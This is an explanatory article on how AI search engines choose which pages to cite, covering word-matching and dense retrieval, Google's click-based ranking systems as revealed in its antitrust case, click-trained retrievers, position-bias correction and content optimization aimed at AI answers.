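# How engagement data and content optimization shape the sources that AI search engines cite

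## How does an AI search engine find and cite its sources?

An AI search engine retrieves web pages for a question and has a language model write an answer with links to some of those pages. Examples include ChatGPT's web search, Perplexity, Microsoft Copilot, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. Researchers call them generative engines. The user gets a few paragraphs with a handful of links, instead of the ranked list of pages to read that a conventional search engine returns.

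Two things influence which of those links are chosen. Some ranking systems learn from what people clicked in the past, and many publishers now write pages in the hope that an AI answer will cite them. Many people worry that both influences favor pages that persuade or sell over pages that are right. The companies keep their ranking code secret, so outsiders infer how the process works from help pages, published retrieval research and recordings of what the engines fetch.

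### One question, followed through

An AI search engine will probably run a search before answering a shopping question such as "which air purifier removes smoke best?", although it could answer from what its language model learned in training. In *From Prompt to Recommendation*, Tannenbaum (2026) examined 80 prompts from real users and found that ChatGPT ran searches for 18 of the 23 commercial prompts but only 2 of the 55 informational ones. The sample is small and Tannenbaum writes for a company that tracks brands in AI answers, but the gap is wide.

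Next the engine uses the question to write its own searches, called sub-queries. Google calls this query fan-out. In an example from its guide for website owners, a person asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the system searches for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may run narrower searches after reviewing the first results. The smoke question might lead to searches for "best air purifier wildfire smoke 2026" and "air purifier smoke test results", and then for a particular machine found in the first round.

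The number of sub-queries varies a lot by version. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) captured the data stream behind the ChatGPT website and counted 1.06 searches per answer under the GPT-5.3 Instant setting. Under GPT-5.4 Thinking, on a smaller set of questions, it counted 11.82, spread over about three rounds. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) sent 651 questions about home internet to a small ChatGPT model through OpenAI's programming interface and found about four searches per question. In 28% of those searches, the model added a brand the user hadn't named, so the searches themselves can help or hurt a purifier maker before the engine fetches any pages.

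The search engine sends the sub-queries to an index, a stored and searchable collection of web pages. Only pages in the index can be cited. Google requires that a page be eligible to appear in ordinary Search with a snippet, and OpenAI asks websites to allow its crawler. A retriever picks a small set of candidates from the index, and a reranker, a slower and more exact model, orders them. The language model then writes an answer based on text from some of these pages, which engineers call grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation. Finally, the search engine adds citations, the links that present pages as sources.

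Real systems are less orderly than this. Jiang and colleagues saw searching and retrieving alternate within one answer. The split between retriever and reranker is the textbook design, and it is partly an inference that commercial engines use it. Chen and Koudas's observations are consistent with that design. For each batch of sub-queries, ChatGPT's interface returned one pooled and re-ranked list, but not the rule used to order it. ChatGPT's own searches had returned all 22,315 URLs that it cited in their replay, so a page that the retriever misses has no chance of being cited, however good it is.

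### Matching words, comparing vectors, reading both together

The oldest retrieval method still in wide use is word matching, and its standard formula is BM25. For each word *w* of the query, it rewards a page *d* that contains the word:

score = sum over *w* of IDF(*w*) × tf × (k₁ + 1) / [tf + k₁ × (1 − b + b × length of *d* / average length)]

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs on the page, and IDF is a weight that is high for rare words and low for common ones. The constant k₁ controls how quickly the benefit of repeating a word levels off, and b controls how much the score drops for long pages. With the values that Tannenbaum uses (k₁ = 1.5 and b = 0.75), a word that occurs once on a page of average length adds 1.0 times its weight to the page's score. Ten occurrences add 2.17 times the weight, and no number of occurrences adds more than 2.5 times. BM25 needs little enough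 computation to search huge collections, which is why *SAGEO Arena* (2026), a complete search-and-answer pipeline that researchers built for testing optimized pages, uses it as the first stage.

BM25 can miss a relevant page that uses different words from the question. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz et al., 2020) gives the example of the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" and a passage that answers it with the word "villain". BM25 doesn't connect the two terms. The paper instead uses a dual encoder, in which one neural network turns the question into a vector, or list of numbers, and another does the same for each passage. The retriever multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products to get their dot product. The passages with the highest dot products become the candidates.

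A simplified example with three numbers per vector shows the arithmetic. The column labels are invented to make the example easier to read. The vectors Karpukhin and colleagues used have 768 numbers, none of which has a label.

| | Air cleaning | Fire smoke | Shopping | Dot product with the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | |
| Laboratory test report | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.81 + 0.72 + 0.10 = 1.63 |
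| "10 best purifiers" list | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.72 + 0.56 + 0.45 = 1.73 |
| Recipe for smoked brisket | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.00 + 0.32 + 0.10 = 0.42 |

The brisket recipe drops out, even though it may contain the word "smoke" more often than either of the other pages. The shopping list scores slightly higher than the test report because the question is worded like a shopping query. The sum does not account for whether the list's author has ever used a purifier.

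The numbers in the vectors come from training. Karpukhin and colleagues trained their encoders on questions, each paired with one passage that holds the answer and several that do not. They converted the dot products into shares that add up to one, then adjusted the encoders to raise the right passage's share. In the toy example, the test report starts with a share of about 0.42 and the list with 0.46. Training raises the report's share if the report is labeled as the right page. If the labels come from click records and people clicked the list, the same procedure raises the list's share instead.

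For questions from real Google searches, the trained retriever placed a passage containing the answer in its top 20 results 78.4% of the time, compared with 59.1% for BM25. BM25 did better on one of the five test sets, where annotators wrote their questions while looking at the passage and so reused its words. The trained retriever is fast because passage vectors do not depend on the question. The system computes all 21 million of them in advance and encodes only the question when it arrives.

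*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that a dual encoder compresses a whole document into one vector before any question exists, so it loses details that only a particular question would make important. For example, a purifier review that says "we would not buy this one for smoke" has a vector close to that of a question about which purifier removes smoke best, because the topic is the same. A cross-encoder, the common type of reranker, reads the question and page as a single text, so it can relate "removes smoke best" to "would not buy". In *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, Nogueira and Cho (2019) adapted the language model BERT to this job and beat the previous best result on a large Microsoft test collection by a relative 27%.

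Reading a question and a page together requires a full run of the model for every pair, which *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (2025) describes as infeasible for a large collection. Search systems therefore work in two stages. In a sample program from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), BM25 fetches 100 candidates and a cross-encoder keeps the best 10. A reranker like this can only reorder the pages retrieved in the first stage, so it cannot recover a good page that the retriever missed.

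### Retrieved, cited, mentioned, clicked, believed

A page's "visibility" in AI answers usually means whether an answer uses the page, how early, and at what length. The word makes it easy to confuse five different outcomes.

A page is retrieved when the engine fetches it as a candidate, but most candidates are never cited. In the replay by Chen and Koudas, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited 3. On the ChatGPT website, Jiang and colleagues counted about 19 main candidates and between 5 and 6 citations under GPT-5.3 Instant. Their citation count includes supporting pages that the user may not see listed separately. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining GEO*, reports a much lower rate from the consultant Suganthan Mohanadasan, who found citations for only 3.1% of 3,554 retrieved pages. These figures come from different versions and counting methods, so none can be taken as the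 rate for ChatGPT in general.

A page is cited when the answer links to it as a source. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) defines a citation as a URL "that the platform identifies as a source". This definition depends only on the platform's choice, so a page can count as cited even if it doesn't support the sentence next to the link. OpenAI warns that citations can be incorrect and tells users to open the source and check.

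An answer mentions a brand or product if it includes the name, with or without a link. For example, the smoke answer could recommend a well-known purifier without citing any page about it. Chen and Koudas studied ChatGPT's mentions of brands that the question had not named, and for 46% of these mentions, no cited page contained the brand's name. They attribute such mentions to what the model learned in training. Tannenbaum is more cautious about the cause, since the name could also have come from a page that the engine read but didn't cite.

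The citation counts above don't measure whether readers click on a source or believe it. Chen and Koudas sent their questions automatically, as did Jiang and colleagues, so no reader was there to follow a link. Someone who asks about smoke may accept the recommendation and buy the machine without opening any of the cited pages, so a page can shape a belief without receiving a visit. Another reader may open the page and decide that it is rubbish. An increase in a company's citations therefore doesn't show that its sales or its readers' opinions have changed, and the presence of a false page among the citations doesn't show that it misled anyone.

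### What makes a page good, and what makes it win

Pages also differ in four properties that tend to occur together but don't always. A page is relevant if it deals with the question, attractive if people want to click it and stay, persuasive if its text moves a reader or a language model toward its conclusion, and accurate if what it says is true. Each invented page below has three of the four.

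| Invented page | Property it lacks | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A lively list of "10 purifiers that crush smoke", with confident prose and made-up test figures | Accuracy | On topic, popular and convincing, but nobody ran the tests |
| A laboratory's scanned report, with sound measurements and a careful argument | Attractiveness | Its title is a document number, and people scroll past it |
| A glossy slideshow that names the right machine and gives no reasons | Persuasiveness | People click it, and leave no surer than they came |
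| A popular and well-argued guide to purifiers for pollen, correct throughout | Relevance | Smoke raises different problems, and the guide skips them |

A clickworthy source is a page that attracts clicks or attention for a query, whether or not it is accurate. A list with made-up figures can be clickworthy, and so can a slideshow that happens to be accurate.

BM25 and the dot product are designed to estimate relevance. A search engine accounts for accuracy only if it also uses something else, such as training labels from people who checked the facts, signals about a website's reputation, or the language model's judgment of what it reads. Google presents grounding as a way to improve the accuracy of AI responses, and OpenAI states that ChatGPT ranks results by multiple factors meant to surface relevant and reliable information. Neither company explains how its ranking distinguishes reliable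 pages from pages that only look reliable.

### Two ways in for a poor source

Suppose the smoke answer cites the list with the made-up figures. That citation could result from engagement data, meaning records of how people behave with search results, such as clicks, hovers, time on a page, and quick returns to the results. If thousands of people chose the list over the laboratory's report because the list had the better title, a ranking model trained on those choices could now place it higher, even if the publisher never thought about AI. To establish this explanation, one has to show that the product ranks with engagement data, as Google's ordinary search does, that clicks on such questions favor the worse page, and that training carries this preference into the ranking.

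Publishers can also try to influence what AI search engines cite by changing their content. Search engine optimization (SEO) means changing web content so that it ranks higher in a conventional list of results, while generative engine optimization (GEO) means changing it so that AI search engines are more likely to retrieve, cite or favor it. According to Rijo, the term GEO comes from a November 2023 paper by Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues. The pages they rewrote became more prominent in answers that a model composed from five given sources. How much GEO differs from SEO depends on the engine. Google maintains that its AI features rely on its core ranking systems, so ordinary SEO still applies and rewriting a page just for AI is unnecessary.

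This route works even if the engine has never recorded a click. Honest publishers can use it too. The laboratory, for example, could give its report a plain-English title and add a paragraph that answers the question directly. The evidence therefore has to show both that optimization changes what a live engine selects and that the pages that gain are less accurate than the ones they displace. A single bad citation doesn't establish either route, because the list may have been the only page in the index that matched the sub-query.

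## Which AI search products rank pages with engagement data?

Google has the best-documented link between clicks and AI answers. Its ordinary search ranks pages partly by what people clicked, and its Gemini chatbot finds web pages with a tool built on a model trained partly on click records. Microsoft's Copilot relies on the rankings of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. OpenAI wants click data to improve ChatGPT's searches, but it is unclear from OpenAI's and Perplexity's testimony whether either company's product already uses such data to rank pages.

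Most of this became public because the US government and many states sued Google for monopolizing search. Google's engineers and executives had to testify about its ranking systems, and the company lost in August 2024. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described those systems again, along with the ones behind AI answers, in its September 2, 2025 opinion on how to restore competition. The court's findings are firm evidence because they rest mostly on sworn testimony, though some of the numbers are redacted.

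The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) is weaker evidence but has more technical detail. This trial exhibit contains notes of a call in which Nayak, Google's vice president of search, briefed Google's lawyers and an expert witness for the company. Nobody on the call was under oath, and Google had a reason to stress how little data its newer models need, because it was preparing to argue that rivals could copy its ranking from a small amount of shared data.

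### A very large table of clicks

Navboost, which one witness described as "just a giant table", is the simplest of Google's systems that use engagement data. For each query and page, it stores the number of clicks over the most recent 13 months, broken down by location and device type.

If thousands of people searched for "best air purifier smoke" on their phones last year, and most clicked the lively list with the made-up test figures while a few clicked the laboratory's report, Navboost would have both click counts. According to the call notes, Google designs its signals so that ranking always moves in the same direction as the signal, so the list's clicks should help it, all else being equal. This doesn't require Navboost to process the text of either page.

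Other companies would find it hard to match the amount of user data Google collects. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that 13 months of Google's user data equals more than 17 years of Bing's, which means Google collects it about 16 times as fast.

Glue is a broader version of the same thing. The court called it a "super query log". For each search, it records:

- the query's text and language, and the user's location and device
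- what Google showed, including the ten ordinary links and extras such as maps and images
- what the user did, such as clicks, hovers and time spent on the results page
- how Google interpreted the query, including spelling corrections

Nayak testified that Glue is just another name for Navboost with all the other features of the results page included.

Google uses many signals besides clicks to rank pages. It has over 100 raw signals, according to the notes from the U.S. Department of Justice. One of them is PageRank, an original Google signal that still feeds into its measure of page quality. Google combines the signals into a handful of top-level scores and then one final score. The public version of the notes doesn't include the weights, so nobody outside the company can tell how many clicks a bad page would need to overtake a good one.

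### From clicks to a Gemini answer

A lookup table has no data on a query that nobody has typed before. A long sub-query such as "air purifier smoke test results independent laboratory 2026" may have little or no click history. For such searches, a model that has learned general patterns from past behavior is more useful than a record of that behavior.

RankEmbed is a dual encoder, like the one Karpukhin and colleagues trained, so it can score a query and page that have never occurred together. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that RankEmbed and a later version, RankEmbedBERT, rely mainly on a sample of 70 days of search logs, whose size is redacted, and on scores that human raters gave to search results. Google trained RankEmbed on a hundredth of the data that its earlier ranking models needed, but RankEmbed still produced better results.

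According to the call notes, Google trains RankEmbed on a sample from a single month, but the opinion gives the period as 70 days. The opinion relies here on testimony from the 2023 trial and the call took place in 2025, so Google may have shortened the period in between. That would fit the remark in the notes that Google has been using less and less data for its machine-learning models. The notes may also describe a different version of the model, or round the period down in a way that suited Google's argument. The discrepancy has little bearing on whether clicks influence the model.

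The evidence on rare queries is similarly mixed. Nayak testified that RankEmbedBERT "particularly helped with long-tail queries", meaning the many searches that few people ever make. According to the notes, however, RankEmbed can perform poorly on them. Both could be true, since a model can beat word matching on rare queries and still do worse on them than on common ones. Performance on rare queries matters for AI search because so many sub-queries are likely to be rare.

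Elizabeth Reid, who runs Google Search, testified that Google uses FastSearch to ground its Gemini models. FastSearch uses RankEmbed signals to produce a short ranked list of web results, and the language model writes its answer from them. It is faster than ordinary Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but its results are lower in quality. Gemini may therefore use worse pages than a person would find by searching Google for the same words, and its citations may differ from Google's public results.

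The chain from a searcher's click to a grounded answer has four links, and both documents bear on each of them.

| Link | Court's opinion | Call notes |
|---|---|---|
| Google records what searchers do | Clicks, hovers, time on the results page, quick returns | Clicks for each query and page, by location and device |
| The records help train RankEmbed | Part of 70 days of search logs, plus human rater scores | A sample from one month of search data |
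| RankEmbed feeds FastSearch | FastSearch ranks a short list of results with RankEmbed signals | FastSearch demonstrates RankEmbed's quality |
| FastSearch grounds the answer | Gemini models, including in the Gemini app | The Gemini app and Vertex AI, Google's cloud service |

There is good evidence that this chain exists, but how much the click data affects Gemini's citations is unknown. Google mixes the click data with rater scores before training, and the public record doesn't show how it weighs the two or how it turns a click into a training label. RankEmbed then picks candidate pages, and Gemini selects from them. The trial evidence did not include an experiment in which Google changed the click data and checked whether Gemini cited different pages, so any claim that clicks pushed a particular bad page into a Gemini answer is a guess.

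The court's description of FastSearch names only RankEmbed signals, so Navboost's 13-month table and Google's quality signals may play no part in Gemini's search. If FastSearch does leave out most of the signals that ordinary Search uses, what RankEmbed learned from clicks and from raters would count for more in Gemini's search than in Google's.

FastSearch also supports other companies' AI products, which can be grounded on Google results through Vertex AI. These companies receive information from the results but not FastSearch's ranked list of pages, because Google wants to protect its intellectual property. The Gemini app receives more than they do, including parts of the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things.

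### Why Google doesn't simply predict clicks

Google keeps 13 months of clicks and uses them as evidence when it ranks pages. But it avoids "predicting clicks", according to the call notes in the U.S. Department of Justice's exhibit, because clicks are easy to manipulate and are a poor proxy for improving the user's experience. A model whose only goal was to predict clicks would put the lively purifier list first whenever its title drew the most people. Google also uses rater scores and other signals, which could put the laboratory's report ahead.

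The notes give three examples of problems Google has tried to correct. An early signal compared how often people saw a link with how often they clicked it. People tend to click whatever comes first, so for a query such as "currency conversion" the signal would keep a decent first result on top even if the second was at least as good. An engineer then devised a version that accounted for the link's position. Google also developed new quality signals against content farms, large sites full of useless pages made to draw search traffic and show ads. After reports that a Holocaust denier topped the results for "did the Holocaust occur", Google changed its ranking so that reliable pages came first.

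These examples are believable, and they show that Google has known for years that popularity doesn't always match quality, but we can't tell from them how much of the problem remains. All three concern ordinary Search, and it isn't clear that FastSearch, which uses fewer signals, benefits from every correction.

The court made separate findings about training Gemini itself. Eli Collins, a vice president at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, testified that Google doesn't use click-and-query data in pre-training. This is the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. Google considered using the data but decided that the benefits weren't worth the cost. According to Google's court filings, witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI said that their companies don't use such data to train their base models either.

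The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called the evidence on later stages of training "sparse". Google uses "Search data" to train MAGIT, a model that helps Gemini write AI Overviews in the right format. The government never explained what this data was, how much of it Google used or whether it mattered. This evidence does not support the claim that Gemini has learned to prefer clickworthy sources, but the court did not find that Google keeps clicks out of the process either.

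This doesn't weaken the case for FastSearch, because the model that writes an answer is different from the model that finds its sources. Even if Gemini wasn't trained on click data, it could still be given pages selected by a retriever that was.

### AI Overviews and AI Mode

The court named only two products in connection with FastSearch, Vertex AI and the Gemini app. It described AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's results page, as a feature that uses a language model to summarize the search results returned for a query. The court also found that FastSearch grounds Google's Gemini models, and AI Overviews runs on a custom Gemini model, but this doesn't establish that AI Overviews uses FastSearch.

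If that description is complete, AI Overviews draws on Google's full ranking, which uses both Navboost and RankEmbed. If it uses FastSearch instead, engagement data still enters through RankEmbed. Either way, clicks probably have some influence on which pages AI Overviews summarizes. Google's statement that its AI features rely on its core ranking systems also supports this conclusion. However, the conclusion is inferred from how the systems fit together, whereas there is a direct finding for the Gemini app.

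There is less evidence for AI Mode, Google's more conversational search. It was new at the time of the hearing, and the court only briefly described how people use it, mainly noting that they ask longer questions. The link between AI Mode and engagement data comes from Google's general statement about its core ranking systems.

All of this describes Google in 2025. According to Nayak's call notes, Google was rethinking its search system "from the ground-up", with language models taking a larger role in retrieval and ranking, so the system's components may have changed since.

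### Copilot, ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta AI

The lawsuit was about Google, so it revealed little about how other companies rank pages. The clearest evidence is about Microsoft. Schechter, a Microsoft witness, told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that the company's chatbot sends its searches to Bing and reads the results. Another witness, Cromwell, testified that "Copilot relies heavily on how Bing is ranking the results", and that Bing's index determines the order of Copilot's citations. Any preference in Bing's ranking can therefore affect Copilot's answers.

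It is less clear from the case whether clicks shape that ranking. Bing receives user data, since the court compared its volume with Google's, and Schechter agreed that seeing more queries could help Bing recognize patterns. It would be surprising if Bing had collected this data for years and never used it to rank pages. But this testimony doesn't describe a Bing counterpart to Navboost or RankEmbed, so it doesn't show that the ranking behind Copilot uses this data, which is the step best documented for Google.

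The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Remedies Closing Argument* (2025), a set of slides shown in court, quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that OpenAI needs no help with its language model but that "the search part can benefit from click-and-query data". This shows what data OpenAI would like to have, but not what ChatGPT ranks with today. OpenAI's public description of "multiple factors" doesn't settle that either. The slides also come from one side of the case, which chose quotations that helped it.

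Turley also testified that OpenAI began building its own index because it had trouble with the quality of results from outside search providers. It asked Google for a partnership to ground ChatGPT's answers, but Google declined. To the extent that ChatGPT still uses an outside provider's results, it indirectly relies on any click signals in that provider's ranking, even if OpenAI has never trained a ranking model on clicks.

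Perplexity's witness, Shevelenko, testified that Perplexity follows the usual sequence of searching, ranking and writing, starting with a search for "high-quality sources". He didn't say in that description what makes a source high-quality, so it doesn't show whether Perplexity ranks pages partly on clicks.

Google agreed to provide Meta with a search interface for grounding its language models, an arrangement OpenAI failed to get. Google's ranking can therefore influence answers from a competitor's chatbot, although the court didn't specify which of Google's ranking systems the interface uses.

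### Sharing Google's clicks with its rivals

The court concluded that Google gained part of its lead in engagement data through illegal exclusive contracts, and ordered it to share some of that data with "qualified competitors". Google must share the user data underlying Glue and RankEmbed at least twice, after steps to protect privacy. The court plans to cap the number of disclosures. Google keeps the rater scores and the models and ranking signals it built from the data. The court also refused to include the data used to train Gemini.

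Excluding rater scores could affect accuracy. A rival that trains a retriever on the shared data would have RankEmbed's data on what people clicked, but not its data on what trained raters thought of the pages. Unless the rival pays for its own raters or finds another check on quality, its retriever could rely more heavily on clicks than Google's does.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which accompanied the final judgment of December 5, explains which companies can qualify for Google's click data. A company must meet data security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to US national security and show that it plans to compete in or with Google's markets. It must also requalify every year. The court said that Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI should have no trouble qualifying, so the makers of Copilot and ChatGPT could both receive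 the data.

Google has appealed the order to share search data. It argued that sharing would cause "irreparable harm" and endanger the privacy of hundreds of millions of Americans, and asked the court to suspend the requirement during the appeal, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*. The court refused in May 2026, but Google may ask again once a competitor is set to receive access, as Perlman reported in *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties* (2026). The government has also appealed, but its complaint is about Google's payments to Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026).

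The order still stood in late November 2026, but its future was uncertain. The appeals court had scheduled oral argument for January (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*) and could not rule before then. It is unclear whether any rival has received Glue or RankEmbed data. In June, *Designing Europe’s Search Data Sharing Rules for Competition in the AI Era* (Cooper and Arnao, 2026) described the technical committee meant to help carry out the order as still being formed.

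By November that committee was working on a different part of the order, which requires Google to supply rivals with finished search results. The committee told the court that AI companies could receive these results but be barred from using them for grounding, as Koenig reported in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (2026). If the court adopted this restriction, ChatGPT couldn't write its answers from Google's results, but OpenAI could still use the shared click data to train its own search.

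Google's rivals may receive its search data in Europe before they do in the United States. In July 2026 the European Commission set binding rules that require Google to share anonymized search data with rival search engines and with AI chatbots that search the web, as Southern reported in *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals* (2026). The rules cover ranking, query, click and view data, and Cooper and Arnao judge the American order substantially narrower. The sharing starts in January 2027, according to The Indian Express' *Google required to open up to AI, search engine rivals*. Google objects that the rules put the privacy and security of millions of Europeans at risk.

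## What does a retriever learn from clicks, and where does that part from accuracy?

A company with a log of searches and clicks can train a retriever without asking anyone whether the clicked pages are accurate. The retriever learns which pages people chose after reading a title and a short summary. Those choices are good evidence of relevance, since most people can spot a page on the wrong topic, but much weaker evidence of accuracy. Someone who needs to look up an answer usually can't tell from a title whether the page has it right, and sometimes can't tell even after reading the page.

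Google's method for RankEmbed isn't public, but other companies and academic researchers have described theirs in enough detail to follow the arithmetic.

### From a click log to training examples

*ScalingNote* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, trains its retriever. For each query in the click log, a page that someone clicked is the positive example, and one randomly chosen page that was shown but not clicked is the "hard negative". It is called hard because the search engine had already rated it highly enough to show. If people clicked the lively purifier list and scrolled past the laboratory's report, the list is the positive and the report may be the hard negative.

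Training adjusts the encoders to reduce a number called the contrastive loss. For a query *q* and its clicked page *d*⁺, it is:

loss = −log [ e^(sim(*q*, *d*⁺)/τ) ÷ sum over every page *d* in the batch of e^(sim(*q*, *d*)/τ) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is their dot product after scaling both to length one. The batch is the group of examples the computer processes together, so it also contains pages from other people's queries. The temperature τ is a small number that controls how much a slight difference in similarity matters. As in Karpukhin and colleagues' training, the fraction is one page's share of the total, in this case the clicked page's. The loss is high when that share is small.

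Suppose the smoke question has a similarity of 0.70 with the list, 0.72 with the report and 0.10 with the brisket recipe, which came into the batch with another query. With τ at 0.1, the list's share is 45% and the loss is 0.80. If training moves the list up to 0.75 and the report down to 0.65, the list's share rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. Huang and colleagues add a second penalty, which disappears only when the clicked page's similarity exceeds the unclicked page's by at least 0.2, so training would keep pushing these two apart. The report began as the closer match and lost its lead because people had scrolled past its title, and neither penalty depends on whether the list's test figures are real.

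Xiaohongshu takes some of its training examples from clicks and some from a cross-encoder that scores how well pages match a query. If two queries share their most important words, the clicked and unclicked pages of one can also become examples for the other. A page that people skipped in one search can therefore rank lower in related searches where nobody saw it.

Treating an unclicked page as a wrong answer is risky, because a searcher who picks one page over another may still find both relevant. In *Establishing Strong Baselines for TripClick Health Retrieval*, Hofstätter, Althammer and colleagues (2022) worked with click logs from Trip, a health search engine. The ready-made training examples included, as negatives, results that had ranked above the clicked one without getting a click. Hofstätter and colleagues suspected that many of these pages were relevant, so they drew new negatives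 from BM25's results, leaving out any page that had been clicked for the query. The same model's score rose from 0.41 to 0.60 on a scale where 1 means that a clicked page always comes first.

Adobe uses a graded label instead of a plain yes or no. Sharma, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation for Domain-specific Question Answering*, built a retriever that finds help pages about Adobe's products and passes them to a language model. It is a small, openly described relative of an AI search engine with a click-trained retriever. The label for a query and a page is:

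relevance = log (clicks on this page for the query ÷ clicks on the most-clicked page for the query)

Training gives more weight to pairs with higher labels, and the logarithm keeps less popular pages from dropping out altogether. The printed formula can't be exactly what Adobe used, because it gives 0 for the most-clicked page and a negative number for every other page, while the paper's sample row has a label of 0.24. Adobe probably shifted or rescaled the values. The label still measures a page's popularity relative to the most-clicked page for the same query, and Adobe could produce it without anyone reading any of the 712,792 rows.

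### A bonus for popular pages

A search engine can also add clicks straight to a page's score. Engineers call this a click prior. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Octen-WebGR*, give the formula for one that they built as a baseline, to compare with a new retriever of their own:

score = cosine similarity + 0.04 × log₁₀(1 + clicks)

The baseline takes the 100 pages most similar to the query and reorders them by this score. Every tenfold increase in clicks adds about 0.04, which sounds tiny, but the leading candidates for a query often have similar cosine scores. With invented figures for the two purifier pages:

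| Page | Similarity | Clicks | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "10 best purifiers" list | 0.63 | 9,999 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| Laboratory test report | 0.70 | 99 | 0.08 | 0.78 |

The list ranks higher even though its similarity score with the question is 0.07 lower. The formula counts all clicks on a page, whatever the query, so most of the list's bonus could have come from people looking for help with hay fever.

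Xu and colleagues built this baseline for navigational queries, in which the user wants one particular page. Someone who types "nyt connections" wants the New York Times puzzle, and the page that most people clicked is almost certainly the right one. So they define the right page as the one with the most clicks for that query in the test month. This test is fair for a login page but would be circular for the smoke question, and they don't propose using the formula for questions like that.

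The bonus helped a lot overall but hurt pages with little click history. The table shows how often the baseline ranked the right page first.

| Navigational searches in September 2026 | Similarity only | With click prior |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24.8% | 46.5% |
| New query, page with plenty of click history | 17.2% | 21.4% |
| New query, page with little click history | 24.3% | 13.1% |

Popular queries dominate real traffic, which makes the bonus look more effective. Xu and colleagues also tested it on 12,967 queries held back from training, split about evenly between well-known and obscure pages, and counted each query once. On these queries, the bonus made almost no difference overall (20.6% without it, 20.8% with it), because obscure pages lost about as much as well-known ones gained.

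Removing the bonus doesn't remove the bias toward popular pages, since training on clicks can also produce it. Xu and colleagues tested retrievers on a smaller index with queries about rarely clicked pages. Six unmodified public embedding models ranked the right page first for 39% to 45% of these queries, compared with 35.2% for the retriever the team had trained on its click data. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to click training, though the models also differ in other ways. This effect would hurt pages like the laboratory's report, but also pages that are rarely clicked because they aren't useful.

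### Correcting for position

*Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* compared users' clicks with an expert's judgments to measure their tendency to click the first result. When the expert considered the first result more relevant than the second, users clicked the first in 20 of 36 cases and the second in only 2. When the expert considered the second more relevant, users still mostly clicked the first. A retriever trained on raw clicks would therefore partly learn to copy the old ranking. If it were then retrained on clicks on its own results, a page's early lead in the ranking could last for years.

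The standard correction starts from a simple model of behavior, the examination hypothesis. Gollapudi and Panigrahy (2010), in *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias*, explain that each position has some probability of being looked at, and that a person who looks then decides whether to click on the basis of the snippet:

chance of a click = chance of seeing the result × chance of clicking it once seen

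If we know the chance that a page is seen, we can divide its click rate by that chance to get the rate at which people click once they see it. Suppose the page at rank 1 gets 30 clicks in 100 searches, and everyone sees it. The page at rank 5 gets 12 clicks in 100, but only 30% of people look that far down. The corrected rates are 0.30 ÷ 1 = 0.30 and 0.12 ÷ 0.30 = 0.40, so the page at rank 5 is more attractive. *Position bias in features* (2024) calls the corrected rate an inverse-propensity-weighted click-through rate, where "propensity" means the chance of being seen.

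Search companies can't watch where everyone looks, so they have to estimate how likely people are to look at each position. One method is to randomize the results for a small percentage of live searches, as Wang, Golbandi and colleagues mention in *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search*. Once the order is random, the pages at rank 5 are on average as good as those at rank 1, so any difference in clicks comes from the position. In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, Craswell and Taylor (2008) did something similar, altering a major search engine's ranking to see how the clicks changed.

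The estimate can still be wrong for a particular query because, as Gollapudi and Panigrahy found, position bias varies with the kind of information people want. Someone comparing purifiers may read much further down the results than someone who wants a company's home page. If 60% of the people who ask about smoke look at rank 5, the corrected rate there is 0.12 ÷ 0.60 = 0.20, and the page at rank 1 is ahead again.

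### Why an attractive title survives the correction

Dividing by the chance of being seen removes only the effect of position. Suppose each publisher in the example finds a catchier title that doubles the clicks from people who see it. The page at rank 1 now gets 60 clicks in 100 and the page at rank 5 gets 24, so the corrected rates double to 0.60 and 0.80. Both pages now count as better answers in the training data, although their content hasn't changed.

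The correction works as designed here, because the second factor in the formula is the chance that a person clicks after seeing the snippet. That chance is a decent measure of relevance if the snippet describes the page accurately, but it is too high if the title oversells the page. A better estimate of who looked at rank 5 can't fix that error.

*Beyond position bias* (Yue, Patel and Roehrig, 2010) found substantial evidence that clicks on Google's search engine favored results with more attractive titles. *Google on presentation bias in search* (2010), a blog post about the study, describes the method as A/B tests, in which different users see different versions of a page. The tests changed which words in the titles and summaries appeared in bold. The result is fairly convincing because bold type can't make the page behind the link more relevant. However, bold query words make a result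 look like a closer match to the query, so the study is much weaker evidence about titles that appeal to users in other ways, such as "10 purifiers that crush smoke".

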